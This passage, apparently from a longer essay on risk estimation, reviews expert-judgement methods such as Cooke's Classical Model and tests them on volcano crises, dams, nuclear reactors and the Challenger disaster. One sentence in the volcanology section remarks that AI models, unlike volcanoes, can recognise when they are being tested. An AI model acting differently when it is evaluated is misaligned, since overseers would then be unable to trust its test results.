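This is convincing evidence that one expert's answers tend to be good or bad together. Cooke and colleagues also argue that it undermines equal weighting, because equal weighting assumes that experts don't differ. I don't think that follows. Even if experts differ in skill, ten questions may be too few to measure the difference well, and equal weights could then still give better answers. The test also can't distinguish a skilled expert from one who was having a good day. If someone is tired and careless throughout a session, all their answers suffer, and scrambling will make this look like a lasting trait.

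### How far to trust a weight

A test of ten questions can miss a good deal of overconfidence. Suppose an expert's 90% ranges contain the truth only 70% of the time, and the tally is 1, 3, 4, 2. The calibration score is 0.31, high enough to pass any ordinary test. With thirty questions in the same proportions, the score would be 0.014. Hanea and Nane show by simulation that the chi-square distribution is also a poor approximation with only ten questions.

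More questions would help to identify bad experts but not to rank good ones. A perfectly calibrated expert's score is about equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, however long the test. If two experts are both perfectly calibrated, there is a 50% chance that one will score at least twice as high as the other, and a 10% chance that one will score at least ten times as high. These differences are entirely due to luck, but the analyst would still turn them into weights.

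Hanea and Nane also describe a case in which the more accurate expert gets the lower calibration score. Two experts state identical ranges for ten questions and differ only in four of their medians. The first expert's four medians are exactly right. Since the rules count an exact hit as falling below the median, the first expert's tally becomes 1, 6, 2, 1 and the calibration score is 0.39. The second expert gets 0.83. Hanea and Nane conclude that people shouldn't read much into differences between scores when both are above about 0.05. That is sensible advice, but the weights are proportional to the scores, so these differences still affect how much each expert counts.

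The weights can also change greatly when the questions change. A 2018 study of melting ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 seed questions. When Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights using every possible set of 13 of those questions, eight experts received some weight at least once, and for seven of them the weight ranged from 0 to 100%. Cooke and colleagues accept that their cross-validation supports the general method and not any particular set of weights. This limits how much it can reassure an evaluator, who will have one panel and one set of weights.

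Many people also dislike giving one expert all the weight. Cooke and Goossens answer that "Zero weight does not mean zero value", since the zero-weight experts usually share much of their knowledge with the experts who get the weight, and also show through their answers how robust the result is. Some evidence supports giving one expert all the weight. On fresh questions, the weighted pool's typical advantage over equal weights was 2.0 times when one expert had all the weight and 1.4 times when several shared it. Adding good experts doesn't always help. Hanea and Nane describe a defence study in which three experts tied for the highest possible calibration score, yet the pool of all three did worse than any of them alone.

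Even so, I would be reluctant to let one person judge the risk of a catastrophe alone. If that person has overlooked a pathway, nobody else's answer can make up for it. A seed test could easily fail to reveal the gap, because someone can estimate ordinary quantities very well without having thought of an unusual way for things to go wrong.

### A test on the Great Barrier Reef

Hemming's group had originally given equal weight to each expert's estimates about the Great Barrier Reef. *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments* (Hemming, Hanea and colleagues, 2020) uses the same data to test whether performance weights would have done better. In the study, 58 experts in eight groups answered 13 questions. Only 23 of the experts had calibration scores above 0.05.

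Performance weighting made little difference to calibration. The median group scored 0.36 with equal weights and with three of the four versions of performance weighting, and 0.27 with the fourth. Information again improved, rising from 1.14 to around 1.6 in most versions. Averaging the experts' quantiles, as the group had done originally, gave similarly narrow ranges but a calibration score of only 0.10. Performance weights sometimes made best estimates less accurate. In some groups, the versions with an optimised cut-off were less accurate than the median individual.

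All of these results come from the same questions that set the weights, so they probably overstate how well the weights perform. Hemming and colleagues say that improvement is not guaranteed. They also show that a single answer can change a calibration score a lot. The best possible score on 13 questions was 0.93, but the best anyone achieved was 0.53, because one extra answer fell outside that expert's range.

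Two of the questions were about counts that could be zero, which caused a separate problem. The method assumes quantities that vary continuously, so the researchers had to replace an expert's zeros with tiny numbers such as 0.00001. When they also changed the true answers for those two questions to 0.000011, which makes no practical difference, most of the pools' median calibration scores rose above 0.53. They recommend avoiding such questions, but that is difficult when studying rare failures, because their count is usually zero.

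The researchers also struggled to think of questions about future events on the reef that they could check against data within three to six months, even though scientists monitor the reef closely. Cooke and Goossens estimate that a full study takes one to three months of a person's work.

Hemming and colleagues think the main benefit of seed questions is that they let people check a pooled judgement, whichever weights produced it. Cooke and Goossens also see no scientific objection to equal weights if the equally weighted pool is acceptably calibrated on the seed questions. One could use the test only to remove experts who fail it badly, then weight the rest equally. That would keep someone like Expert C from getting a third of the weight, and it would avoid ranking a score of 0.83 above one of 0.39 when ten questions are too few to separate them. But it would give up Cooke's guarantee about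 honesty, and it would need its own test on fresh questions before anyone relied on it.

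## The record in volcanology

Volcanologists took up Cooke's Classical Model because of a 1976 crisis on the French Caribbean island of Guadeloupe, where scientists argued in public while tens of thousands of people lived away from their homes. In 1902 an eruption on nearby Martinique had killed about 29,000 people within minutes, and the authorities on Guadeloupe would do almost anything to avoid another such disaster.

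### Guadeloupe, 1976

The volcano, La Soufrière, normally produced about 15 recorded earthquakes a month. By June 1976 it was producing about 45 times as many, according to the timeline in Hincks, Komorowski and colleagues (2014), *Retrospective analysis of uncertain eruption precursors at La Soufrière volcano, Guadeloupe, 1975–77*. On 8 July it exploded, but released only steam and old rock. The main fear was a magmatic eruption, in which fresh molten rock reaches the surface. Such an eruption can send a pyroclastic flow, a fast avalanche of hot gas and ash, through a town.

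The scientists disagreed about whether magma was rising. Haroun Tazieff, who ran the volcano observatories of a Paris institute, played down the danger. On 10 August John Tomblin, a seismologist from Trinidad, put the chance that magma was present at 25% and the chance of a large eruption if magma was present at 50%, which together give a 12.5% chance of a large eruption. Two days later, some scientists reported fresh volcanic glass in the ash, a sign of new magma. On 15 August the prefect, the French government's representative, ordered the evacuation of about 73,600 people, and the next day he put the chance that nothing would happen at 1 in 10,000.

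Tazieff returned at the end of the month and contradicted Robert Brousse, who headed the government's scientific committee and thought a huge explosion was coming. An explosion on 30 August injured Tazieff at the summit. The next day, he still said people could safely return to work during the daytime.

In September the Los Alamos laboratory found no fresh glass in ash from the July explosion. Researchers later traced the supposedly fresh glass to an eruption in 1530. The evacuation ended in December. The volcano had produced 26 steam explosions by March 1977, but no magmatic eruption followed and nobody died. The evacuation cost about $342 million at the time, not counting uninsured losses.

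The crisis badly damaged the volcanologists' credibility. In response, Willy Aspinall and Gordon Woo proposed in a 1994 paper that scientists use Cooke's method during eruptions. *Structured Elicitation of Expert Judgment for Probabilistic Hazard and Risk Assessment* (Aspinall, 2006) explains that people are reluctant to state their real beliefs about life-and-death matters in front of colleagues, politicians and journalists, and that a semi-confidential poll makes it easier to speak candidly.

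### The Montserrat panels

The first chance to try this came in July 1995, when the Soufrière Hills volcano erupted on Montserrat, a British island of about 12,000 people. In the first weeks, the scientists hastily drew up seed questions to test judgement about hazards more than scholarship. The questions covered the percentage of deaths that pyroclastic flows had caused worldwide and the published cost of a well-known evacuation.

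Over the next decade, more than 70 scientists and technical staff worked at the island's observatory, and nearly all of them took the test and joined the elicitations. They included local technicians, whose views would probably have been ignored in a traditional hierarchy. Hincks and colleagues note that in 1995 and 1996 the group often finished an elicitation in about an hour and had the results an hour later.

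The highest weight any expert received was 48,000 times the lowest. Analysts sometimes narrow such gaps by treating the answers as if they came from fewer seed questions. Cutting the effective number of questions to a third reduced the ratio on Montserrat to 27 to 1. (The same cut would raise the calibration score of Expert C in the earlier example from 0.000005 to about 0.03.) This adjustment widens the pooled ranges because poor performers keep some influence. Aspinall considers the wider ranges a conservative picture of the real scientific uncertainty. The adjustment also makes the weights depend partly on a setting the analyst chooses.

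In June 1997 a pyroclastic flow killed 19 people inside the area officials had closed. The British government then appointed a risk assessment panel, which a Scientific Advisory Committee replaced in 2003. The committee usually met every six months and worked with the observatory's staff. Aspinall and Wadge (2015) explain in *Risk assessment case history* that the panels kept the same method from 1997 onwards so that people could compare one assessment with the next. If the method had changed, nobody could have told whether a higher figure meant a more dangerous volcano.

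At each meeting, the experts usually gave probabilities for 10 to 30 scenarios over the next year, such as an explosion or a large collapse of the lava dome. In one typical question, they estimated the chance that, given current conditions, the first significant development within a year would be the return of flowing lava. The panel's median was 34%, with a range from 6% to 66%. A forecast lapsed as soon as something significant happened, because it was based on conditions that no longer held.

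### From forecasts to risks for residents

The analysts fed these distributions into a Monte Carlo simulation, a program that simulates many possible futures. In each run, the program draws a probability for each hazard from the panel's range and calculates whether the hazard occurs, how far it reaches and, using census data, how many people it kills. Pyroclastic flows kill almost everyone in their path, so the results depend heavily on where people live.

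Suppose there is a 3% chance of a large collapse next year and a 10% chance that the resulting flow reaches a certain village. Someone who never leaves the village has about a 0.3% chance of dying, and someone who only works there 40 hours a week has about a 0.07% chance. The real simulations produced such figures for residents and workers in each zone. They also estimated the chance that the volcano would kill more than a given number of people. The committee could then show how much evacuating a larger area would reduce the risk, and compare the danger with that from hurricanes and earthquakes.

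It is hard to tell how much officials relied on these figures. The observatory gave the day-to-day advice, and officials didn't formally tell the committee why they moved a boundary. Nobody had decided what level of volcanic risk was tolerable, so no figure triggered an evacuation automatically. Aspinall and Wadge say that few decisions, if any, can be linked directly to the committee's advice, though most were consistent with it. They add that several later flows travelled further towards populated areas and could easily have hurt people if officials hadn't restricted access. When they wrote, the volcano had killed nobody since June 1997.

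### How accurate the forecasts were

Aspinall and Wadge, who also published a longer review of the Montserrat assessments in 2014, checked 110 of the panels' forecasts against what happened. They used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A 30% forecast of something that doesn't happen scores 0.09, and lower is better. The skill score compares this with the score of a baseline forecast that uses no current information:

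skill = 1 − (forecast's Brier score / baseline's Brier score)

A positive result means that the forecast beat the baseline. *Some Case Histories of Expert Elicitation* (Aspinall, 2013) reports that 84 of the 110 forecasts (76%) did so. Of the 75 forecasts about life-threatening events, 61 beat the baseline. Aspinall and Wadge give this as 83%, but 61 out of 75 is 81%. Of the other 35 forecasts, 23 (66%) beat the baseline.

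These numbers are encouraging, but they are weak evidence of skill. In Aspinall's slides, the baseline's score is the average it would get over many years. If the analysts compared this average with one forecast at a time, as seems likely from the counts, the test was too easy. Suppose an event happens in 20% of years. The baseline's average score is 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16. A forecaster with no skill who says 20% every year will get a better score, 0.04, in each year without the event, and so will beat the baseline 80% of the time. The average skill over all 110 forecasts would be much more informative than the number of positive scores, but the two accounts give only the latter.

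The 110 forecasts were also not 110 separate tests, because a committee that meets every six months and forecasts a year ahead will often forecast the same events twice. And the people who checked the forecasts had helped run the panels.

Aspinall and Wadge also found that in 17 years no hazard surprised the scientists or exceeded the size and intensity they had allowed for. This may be more impressive than a count of good forecasts because, unlike such a count, it is some evidence that the panels weren't leaving out important scenarios.

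The estimates of deaths are much harder to check. Officials moved people out of the most dangerous places, so nobody knows how many would have died if they had stayed. The published counts also don't include equally weighted forecasts for comparison with the weighted ones, so they can't show whether the seed questions improved the advice. They mainly support the use of regular, recorded elicitation.

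### A network for Guadeloupe

In 2007, seven volcanologists met for two days to work out what the evidence from 1976 should have implied. Hincks and colleagues turned the group's answers into a Bayesian network. Its hidden states included magma stirring deep underground and magma rising towards the surface. Its ten observable signals covered several measures of earthquakes, two tilt measurements, steam vents, sulphur dioxide, fresh glass and continuous tremor. Hincks and colleagues gave all seven experts equal weight because the group was small and its members had different specialties.

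The experts had to say how likely each signal was if a hidden state was present and if it was absent. The medians below come from the record of the elicitation, *A Bayesian Belief Network for a retrospective analysis of the 1976 Guadeloupe volcanic crisis*, and dividing them gives rough likelihood ratios:

| Signal | Hidden state | Probability if present | Probability if absent | Likelihood ratio |
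|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many earthquakes that people felt | Deep magmatic unrest | 0.50 | 0.0004 | about 1,200 |
| Many earthquakes on instruments | Deep magmatic unrest | 0.56 | 0.0096 | 58 |
| Fresh glass in the ash | Rising magma | 0.79 | 0.16 | 4.9 |
| Sulphur dioxide | Rising magma | 0.69 | 0.50 | 1.4 |
| Tilt on experimental meters | Deep ground deformation | 0.82 | 0.75 | 1.1 |

The ratio of 1,200 is very uncertain. The experts' range for the 0.0004 figure was 0.0000002 to 0.05, and a value of 0.05 would cut the ratio to 10. The first two rows also overlap, because the instruments record the earthquakes people feel. The experts gave a probability for each row without considering the other, so the network may count some of this evidence twice.

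Even very strong evidence of deep unrest does little by itself to show that an eruption is coming, since the experts thought that unrest leads to rising magma within three months only about 10% of the time. The glass was more directly relevant but much weaker evidence. If we apply its ratio to Tomblin's estimate, the chance of magma rises from 25% to 62%, and the chance of a large eruption from 12.5% to 31%. Those chances would have been a good reason to worry, but they are far below the prefect's near-certainty.

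For 31 August 1976, the network gave about a 40% chance of a magmatic eruption within three months and a 50% chance of no eruption. Hincks and colleagues conclude that the evacuation was defensible, but that scientists who were sure either way had no good grounds for their certainty. This seems right, since a 40% chance of a catastrophe is ample reason to move people, even if it then doesn't happen.

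However, the network gave only about a 10% chance to a steam eruption, which is what happened. Nine more steam explosions followed in the next three months. Hincks and colleagues acknowledge that the network didn't raise the chance of another explosion after one had occurred. The experts also knew how the crisis had ended and admitted that they couldn't fully return to the thinking of 1976.

### Networks for Montserrat

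Aspinall demonstrated a network that estimated the chance that the eruption on Montserrat would restart. The estimate started at 23%, rose to 42% once the network included swelling ground and high gas output, and rose to 63% once it also included low-frequency earthquakes.

A more ambitious network barely moved. For Sheldrake, Aspinall and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding causality and uncertainty in volcanic observations*, ten experts met in October 2013 to judge when the volcano would next erupt, more than three years after it had gone quiet. The network first used the volcano's long-term behaviour, based on its continuing release of gas and the trend in its eruptions. It then added current monitoring data:

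| Next eruption | From long-term behaviour | After adding monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Within 1 year | 38% | 32% |
| In 1 to 5 years | 38% | 35% |
| In 5 to 30 years | 15% | 20% |
| After 30 years or more | 9% | 13% |

The monitoring data gave a likelihood ratio of about 0.77 for an eruption within a year. They changed the odds only slightly because the experts disagreed about what they meant. Three experts thought the swelling ground meant the volcano was building towards an eruption, while most of the others were unsure.

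The network averaged three monitoring signals, with weights of 0.41 for gas, 0.38 for ground deformation and 0.21 for earthquakes. These weights reflect how narrow the experts' ranges were, so a signal counted for more if the experts felt sure what it meant, whether or not they were right. If each signal alone implied a 70% chance that pressure was building, the average would be 70%. Combining them as independent evidence, from a starting point of 50%, would give 93%. The right answer probably lies between the two. Experts who found one signal worrying tended to find the others worrying too, which suggests that they weren't interpreting the three independently.

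When Sheldrake and colleagues asked the experts directly for the chance that nothing significant would happen in the next year, the pooled answer was 67%. The network's figure for no eruption was 68%. The agreement is reassuring, but it also means that the network barely changed the overall estimate. It was more useful for showing where the uncertainty came from. The volcano had still not erupted by September 2016, which supports the forecast only weakly.

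### Whakaari/White Island

On 9 December 2019, Whakaari, a volcanic island in New Zealand that tourists used to visit, erupted and killed 22 people. On 29 October, scientists had put the chance of an eruption at 0.1% to 0.2%, according to *Latest calculations show “medium likelihood” of Whakaari/White Island eruption* (2019) by GNS Science, the national geological institute. GNS Science compared this figure with a 24-hour forecast, so it was presumably also a daily chance.

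The estimate could have been right even though the volcano erupted. A volcano with a 0.15% chance of erupting each day will erupt about once every two years, and the chance of an eruption in the 41 days up to 9 December would be about 6%. The eruption is still evidence that the estimate was too low. A daily chance of 1.5% would have meant a 46% chance of an eruption in those 41 days, so the outcome favours the higher estimate by a factor of about 8. But each quiet period of the same length favours the lower estimate by a factor of about 1.75, so four of them would more than cancel out the eruption. To judge the forecasters fairly, we would need to include all the quiet weeks for which they gave similar estimates, as well as the famous forecast.

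The October figure was also out of date by December. On 18 November GNS Science raised the alert level and warned that the island had become more hazardous than in previous weeks (1News, *Volcanic activity ramps up on Whakaari/White Island, prompting 'hazard' warning*, 2019). Gillian Jolly, a scientist at GNS, later told a court that the eruption had been impossible to predict, according to Walton, who covered the trial for RNZ. She may well be right about its timing, but people can still decide whether a known probability is acceptable. At 0.15% a day, a tourist who spent 90 minutes on the island had roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance of being there during an eruption. A guide who made 200 such visits in a year would have had a nearly 2% chance.

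The forecasts after the disaster are a better test, because there were more of them. GNS Science put the chance of another eruption in the next 24 hours at 40–60% on 11 December and, according to Scoop's *Risk of Whakaari/White Island eruption remains high* (2019), at 50–60% the next day. *Whakaari/White Island likelihood of future eruption* (Deligne, 2019) gave 35–50% for 14 December. GeoNet, the institute's monitoring service, gradually lowered the range in further updates, and Deligne gave 20–40% on 18 December. No further eruption followed. Even using the low end of the range for each of the seven days covered here (11–18 December, except the 13th), the chance of no eruption on any of them was only about 6%.

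This suggests that the scientists overestimated the danger after the eruption, but the evidence is weaker than the 6% implies, because one mistaken belief about the magma could have raised all seven estimates. RNZ's *Lava visible on Whakaari/White Island, but eruption unlikely* (2020) reported that the daily estimate had fallen to 1% by 22 January, when lava was visible in the vents.

### What volcanologists have to work with

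Whakaari's forecasters could compare their estimates with the outcome a day later, and Montserrat's panels could do so within a year. Both groups made the same kind of forecast many times, which is the only way to find out whether events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. Their instruments recorded earthquakes, gas and ground movement regardless of what anyone believed, and the volcanoes, unlike AI models, couldn't recognise that they were being tested.

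Volcanologists can also learn from similar volcanoes elsewhere, though they disagree about how much. When Sheldrake and colleagues asked 12 people who had taken part in the Montserrat discussions, five thought the volcano's own data were much more important than evidence from other volcanoes, and five found both about equally useful. The remaining two gave little weight to data from other volcanoes but a lot to theories that scientists had developed from them.

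## The record in engineering

Unlike volcanologists, engineers can occasionally test their predictions by making a structure fail on purpose. In 1974 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology piled more fill on a test embankment near Boston until the soft clay underneath gave way. For *Reliability of Embankment Performance Predictions* (1976), Hynes and Vanmarcke asked seven internationally known engineers to predict the height at which this would happen. Each engineer also gave a range that they thought had a 50% chance of containing the true height. The clay failed after another 18.7 feet of fill. According to *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), none of the seven ranges contained the true height.

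If seven well-calibrated engineers made independent errors, they would all miss only once in 128 tests. But these engineers judged the same embankment from similar information, so one odd feature of the clay could have misled all of them. In the extreme case, seven well-calibrated engineers who gave identical ranges would all miss half the time. The test is therefore good evidence of overconfidence, but one embankment can't show how large the overconfidence usually is. The result does fit a broader pattern. *The reliability of the geotechnical enterprise* (Christian, 2007) describes how groups of experts estimate average trends well but give ranges that are too narrow.

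Two years after the Boston test, the Teton Dam in Idaho collapsed while its reservoir was filling for the first time. A congressional committee blamed engineers who were certain they had solved the problems that arose during construction. Slovic and colleagues point out that engineers typically didn't calculate a failure probability for a new dam, although about 1 in 300 failed on first filling.

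### Internal erosion in dams

Water seeping through an earth dam can carry soil away from the inside until the dam collapses. How often the dam needs inspecting depends on how quickly this happens. *Use of expert opinion elicitation to quantify the internal erosion process* (Brown and Aspinall, 2004) applied Cooke's Classical Model to estimate the speed in British dams. Eleven experts answered 74 questions, including 11 seed questions, and had to finish during the workshop so that nobody could look up the answers.

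The experts had rated one another at an earlier workshop for the same study. Some did much worse on the seed questions than their colleagues might have expected, and others did much better. Brown and Aspinall say such mismatches are common, because well-regarded specialists can be strongly opinionated, while people who seem indecisive may be better at judging uncertainty.

Brown and Aspinall used the scores to set the weights, but they chose a cut-off that kept a majority of the panel. Six experts received some weight and the other five received none. Among those six, the highest weight was about nine times the lowest.

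The panel's best estimate was that, once engineers had noticed serious erosion, 2% of dams with clay cores would fail within a day and only 2% would last longer than about four months. In a separate industry questionnaire, 19 people reported 34 serious incidents and thought that 75% of the dams would have lasted longer than four months if nobody had intervened. Brown and Aspinall describe the study's findings as broadly consistent with the questionnaire, but this seems too generous on how long the dams would last, which mattered most to inspectors.

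Neither figure is an observed time to failure. In the reported incidents, people intervened before anyone could find out how long the dam would have lasted. *Developments in management of reservoir safety in UK* records no fatal dam failure in the UK since the first Reservoirs Act of 1930, and about three incidents a year in which engineers have to empty a reservoir urgently. This safety record is excellent, but it provides almost no data for checking the experts' estimates. The study tested the experts on seed questions but couldn't test their answers about dams that collapse.

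The experts' growing agreement is also hard to interpret. At the first workshop, their answers to some questions split into a high group and a low group. Most of these splits disappeared after more discussion and the addition of two academics. The experts may have corrected misunderstandings or just moved towards one another.

American dam agencies use expert judgement without seed questions. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Subjective Probability* (2019) teaches a procedure in which a team lists the evidence for and against each step towards a failure. Each member then privately estimates the step's probability, and the group discusses the estimates, usually starting from the median. The training slides warn that people are poorly calibrated for probabilities below about 1%, so teams split a rare failure into steps with larger probabilities.

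The slides contain two scales for turning words into numbers, and "very unlikely" means 10% on one and 1% on the other. If a team rated three successive steps "very unlikely", multiplying the three probabilities would give 1 in 1,000 on the first scale and 1 in a million on the second.

Regulators accept this kind of analysis. FERC's *Risk Analysis* (2020), guidance from the federal commission that oversees many American hydropower dams, refers readers to a best-practice manual for the current methods. Regulators may be right to accept it, since a consistent method helps officials decide which dams to repair first. But their acceptance isn't evidence that dams with an estimated risk of 1 in 10,000 fail at that rate.

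The wording of a question can greatly change the answer, even with Cooke's method. *Expert judgment-based reliability analysis of the Dutch flood defense system* compares two approaches. When experts estimated how much water it would take to break at least one dike, the resulting failure probabilities ranged from 1 in 30 to 1 in 17,000 a year, which the researchers considered plausible. When experts instead adjusted the results of existing models, most of the probabilities were implausibly high. The researchers attribute this to detailed questions that gave the experts no clear reference values. They judged plausibility without comparing the probabilities with actual floods, but the study shows that weighting experts well doesn't make up for asking them questions they don't know how to answer.

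### Nuclear reactors

The *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), which Norman Rasmussen led for American regulators, was the first full attempt to calculate the risk of a reactor accident. Its analysts examined two plants in detail. They used event trees to trace how an initial fault might develop into an accident, and fault trees to estimate how often each safety system would fail. Where failure records were sparse, they relied on expert judgement. They put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, with an upper bound of about 1 in 3,300.

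Fault trees work best when engineers can list all the parts that might fail. *Geotechnical Systems, Uncertainty, and Risk* (2023) contrasts an analysis of reactors with one of a Japanese tank farm a few years later. Engineers could count the farm's tanks and pipes, but its safety also depended on variable soil and on earthquakes, which the reactor analysis had not included.

In 1978 a review committee under the physicist Harold Lewis praised the study's methods but was "certain that the error bands are understated", though it couldn't say by how much. Slovic and colleagues quote the committee's reasons, which included inadequate data, poor statistics and inconsistent treatment of uncertainty. They add that the study had set its ranges with a procedure that psychologists had found to make people overconfident. In the 2021 interview *Building on Foundations*, Cooke credits the study with publishing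 all the experts' raw answers, which revealed very large disagreements, but says that it chose its final distributions in "a rather inscrutable fashion".

The committee's criticism soon gained some support. In March 1979 part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, after American power reactors had run for roughly 400 reactor-years. The study's best estimate implied a 2% chance of at least one core melt in that time, and its upper bound implied about 11%. A melt was therefore between 5 and 6 times as likely under the upper bound as under the best estimate. The study did better at predicting the kind of accident, since it had identified small leaks and human error as major sources of risk, and both contributed to this one.

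A worldwide count points in the same direction. By the time of the Fukushima accident in 2011, power reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years, and severe core damage had occurred at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. If we count Fukushima's three damaged reactors as one event, because the same tsunami damaged them all, the rate is about one event per 4,800 reactor-years. If the study's best estimate of 1 in 20,000 were right, the chance of three or more events would have been about 4%. This is a crude test because Chernobyl had a very different design and the study covered only American plants. Still, the record fits the upper part of the study's range better than its best estimate.

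The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's next major study, *Severe Accident Risks* (1990), usually known as NUREG-1150, used a much more formal process to elicit expert judgement. Reviewers of a 1987 draft had criticised its use of expert judgement, so the commission repeated that part. It recruited experts from universities, laboratories and industry, trained them to state probabilities and gave them time to study the questions. The experts discussed the evidence together, but specialists in elicitation interviewed each of them separately and recorded their reasons. The analysts then gave each expert's answers equal weight.

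The study covered five plants. For faults arising inside the Surry plant in Virginia, it estimated an average core-damage frequency of about 1 in 25,000 a year, with a 90% range from 1 in 150,000 to 1 in 7,700. Operating experience can hardly test such a figure, because even if the true risk were ten times as high, five such plants would have a 94% chance of running for 30 years without core damage. The commission has since used this kind of analysis widely in its regulation, but the elicitation had no seed questions, so its users can't tell whether the experts were well calibrated.

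In the 1990s, the commission and the European Union jointly studied what would happen after a release of radioactive material. This time the panels did answer seed questions. For example, an expert on how plumes spread might estimate measurements from an experiment in which researchers had released a tracer gas and recorded how much reached instruments downwind. Comparing the estimates with the measurements could show whether the expert judged the spread of a gas well, but not how likely a reactor was to release radioactive material.

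Even so, the joint studies weighted the experts equally. Cooke and Goossens explain that the organisers had chosen balanced panels so that each group with an interest in the result would have the same influence. They call this a political consensus, in contrast to the rational consensus that Cooke's method aims for. The organisers had a practical reason, since one side might have found it hard to accept a result that favoured the other side's experts. But people may accept a balanced panel for reasons that have little to do with its accuracy, so anyone relying on the studies should check how the equally weighted answers scored on the seed questions.

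### The Space Shuttle

After the Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in January 1986, killing its seven crew members, the physicist Richard Feynman asked people at NASA how likely they had thought such a loss was. He reported in *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle* (1986) that working engineers put the risk at around 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. At that lowest rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expected to lose only one.

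*Shuttle Risk Progression* (2011), a retrospective analysis by Hamlin and colleagues at NASA, put the risk at about 1 in 10 for the early flights and about 1 in 90 by the end of the programme. The analysts could take into account hazards that NASA had recognised only after losing a second shuttle, *Columbia*, in 2003. It is therefore fairer to ask why the managers of 1986 didn't move towards the engineers' 1 in 100 than to criticise them for not saying 1 in 10.

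The flight record before the accident was almost no help in choosing between the estimates, although 24 successes in a row may have felt reassuring. *Challenger* was lost on the 25th flight:

| Risk per flight | Chance of 24 safe flights | Chance of 24 safe flights and then a loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.98% | 0.001% |
| 1 in 100 | 79% | 0.79% |
| 1 in 10 | 8% | 0.80% |

The 24 successes favoured the managers' figure over the engineers' by a factor of less than 1.3. With the accident included, the record favoured the engineers' figure by a factor of nearly 800. It fitted 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 about equally well, so the case for NASA's later figure depends on the detailed analysis of hazards.

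There was better evidence before the launch. Feynman cites a range safety officer who had counted 121 failures in about 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or roughly 1 in 24. The officer thought mature rockets might achieve 1 in 50, and special care might bring the risk below 1 in 100. Managers could reasonably argue that NASA took more care with rockets that carried people, but that care would have had to reduce the historical failure rate about 4,000-fold to reach 1 in 100,000.

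NASA's figure probably didn't change in response to the record of rocket failures because it was based on how safe the Shuttle was supposed to be rather than on evidence. Feynman quotes an official argument that, since the Shuttle carried people, its chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". He couldn't tell whether this meant that the chance *was* close to 1 or that it *ought* to be.

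NASA also had a history of distrusting unwelcome numbers. According to *The Space Shuttle* (1989), by Bell and Esch, an early calculation put the Apollo programme's chance of landing astronauts on the Moon and bringing them back at less than 5%. NASA's leaders feared that such figures would do great harm and turned away from numerical risk estimates. The calculation seems to have been far too pessimistic, since six of the seven attempted landings succeeded. But because NASA gave up on the method instead of correcting it, engineers lost a way to get bad news into the official figure.

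Managers also treated a warning as reassurance. On several flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets. In one case it had burned through a third of an O-ring's radius, and NASA described this as a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the designers hadn't intended the rings to erode at all, so any erosion meant something was happening that NASA didn't understand.

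The night before the Challenger launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters argued that cold weather would stop the O-rings from sealing. The discussion of past flights focused on the seven with O-ring damage, which were launched at 53°F to 75°F and showed no obvious pattern. Including the flights without damage would have shown a clear link to cold, since all four flights below 65°F had damage, compared with only three of about twenty warmer ones. In *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989), Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley used data available before the launch to estimate the chance of a catastrophic joint failure. Their estimate was at least 13% at 31°F, roughly the temperature that morning, and about 2% at 60°F.

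The people in the discussion could have made this comparison, since nobody had hidden the missing flights. But several of them later said that managers had in effect asked the engineers to prove the launch was unsafe, when the usual rule was to prove it was safe. That standard was very hard to meet with a handful of data points and one evening. The best summary of the engineers' evidence would have been a probability of failure well above the official one, but NASA had no procedure that required anyone to produce it.

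The space industry adopted formal elicitation methods early. Cooke names studies at the European Space Agency's research centre as the first applications of the Classical Model. Brown and Aspinall credit the *Challenger* disaster with prompting the development of formal elicitation, but this overstates its role, because the Delphi method and the *Reactor Safety Study* were older.

### Earthquakes at nuclear sites

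A nuclear plant has to withstand earthquake shaking so rare that there may be no record of anything like it nearby. Seismologists estimate how often each level of shaking will occur from the faults in the region, the earthquakes those faults might produce and how the ground carries the waves. In the 1980s, two large American studies, one by the Lawrence Livermore laboratory and one by the electricity industry, produced very different estimates for many of the same sites. Regulators and the industry set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to find out why. Its report, *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (1997), concluded that much of the disagreement came from how the studies had used their experts.

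The committee defined four levels of study, and critical sites such as nuclear plants normally call for Level 3 or 4. In a typical Level 3 study, a small team of evaluators first collects the data and identifies the most important questions. At a workshop, scientists then argue as proponents for the models they favour, and the evaluators question them. The evaluators are supposed to set aside their own theories and judge all the models impartially. At a later workshop, they present a preliminary result and look for weaknesses in it.

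The evaluators put their judgements into a logic tree, whose branches represent competing models, and weight each branch by how credible they find it. *Geotechnical Systems, Uncertainty, and Risk* explains that such a tree is meant to separate uncertainty from lack of knowledge from variation that the analysts treat as random. For example, the evaluators might give one model of ground shaking a weight of 70% and another 30%. If the first model implies a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of dangerous shaking and the second implies 1 in 1,000, the weighted average is 0.7 × 0.01% + 0.3 × 0.1%, or about 1 in 2,700.

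The finished tree should represent the centre, body and range of technically defensible interpretations, meaning the best-supported view, the spread of reasonable alternatives and the less likely views that someone could still defend. A separate peer review panel follows the study from the beginning and checks whether the evaluators considered all the important data and models, explained their weights and followed the procedure. The panel doesn't produce a competing estimate.

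The SSHAC procedure avoids performance weights mainly because its experts are supposed to learn from one another and represent the whole field's knowledge. Their final judgements are therefore neither independent nor purely personal, whereas Cooke's method scores each expert separately. Supporters can also argue that a good score on measurable seed questions may be weak evidence of how well an expert can judge an earthquake that happens once in 10,000 years, and that discussion can reveal why experts disagree, which a score can't.

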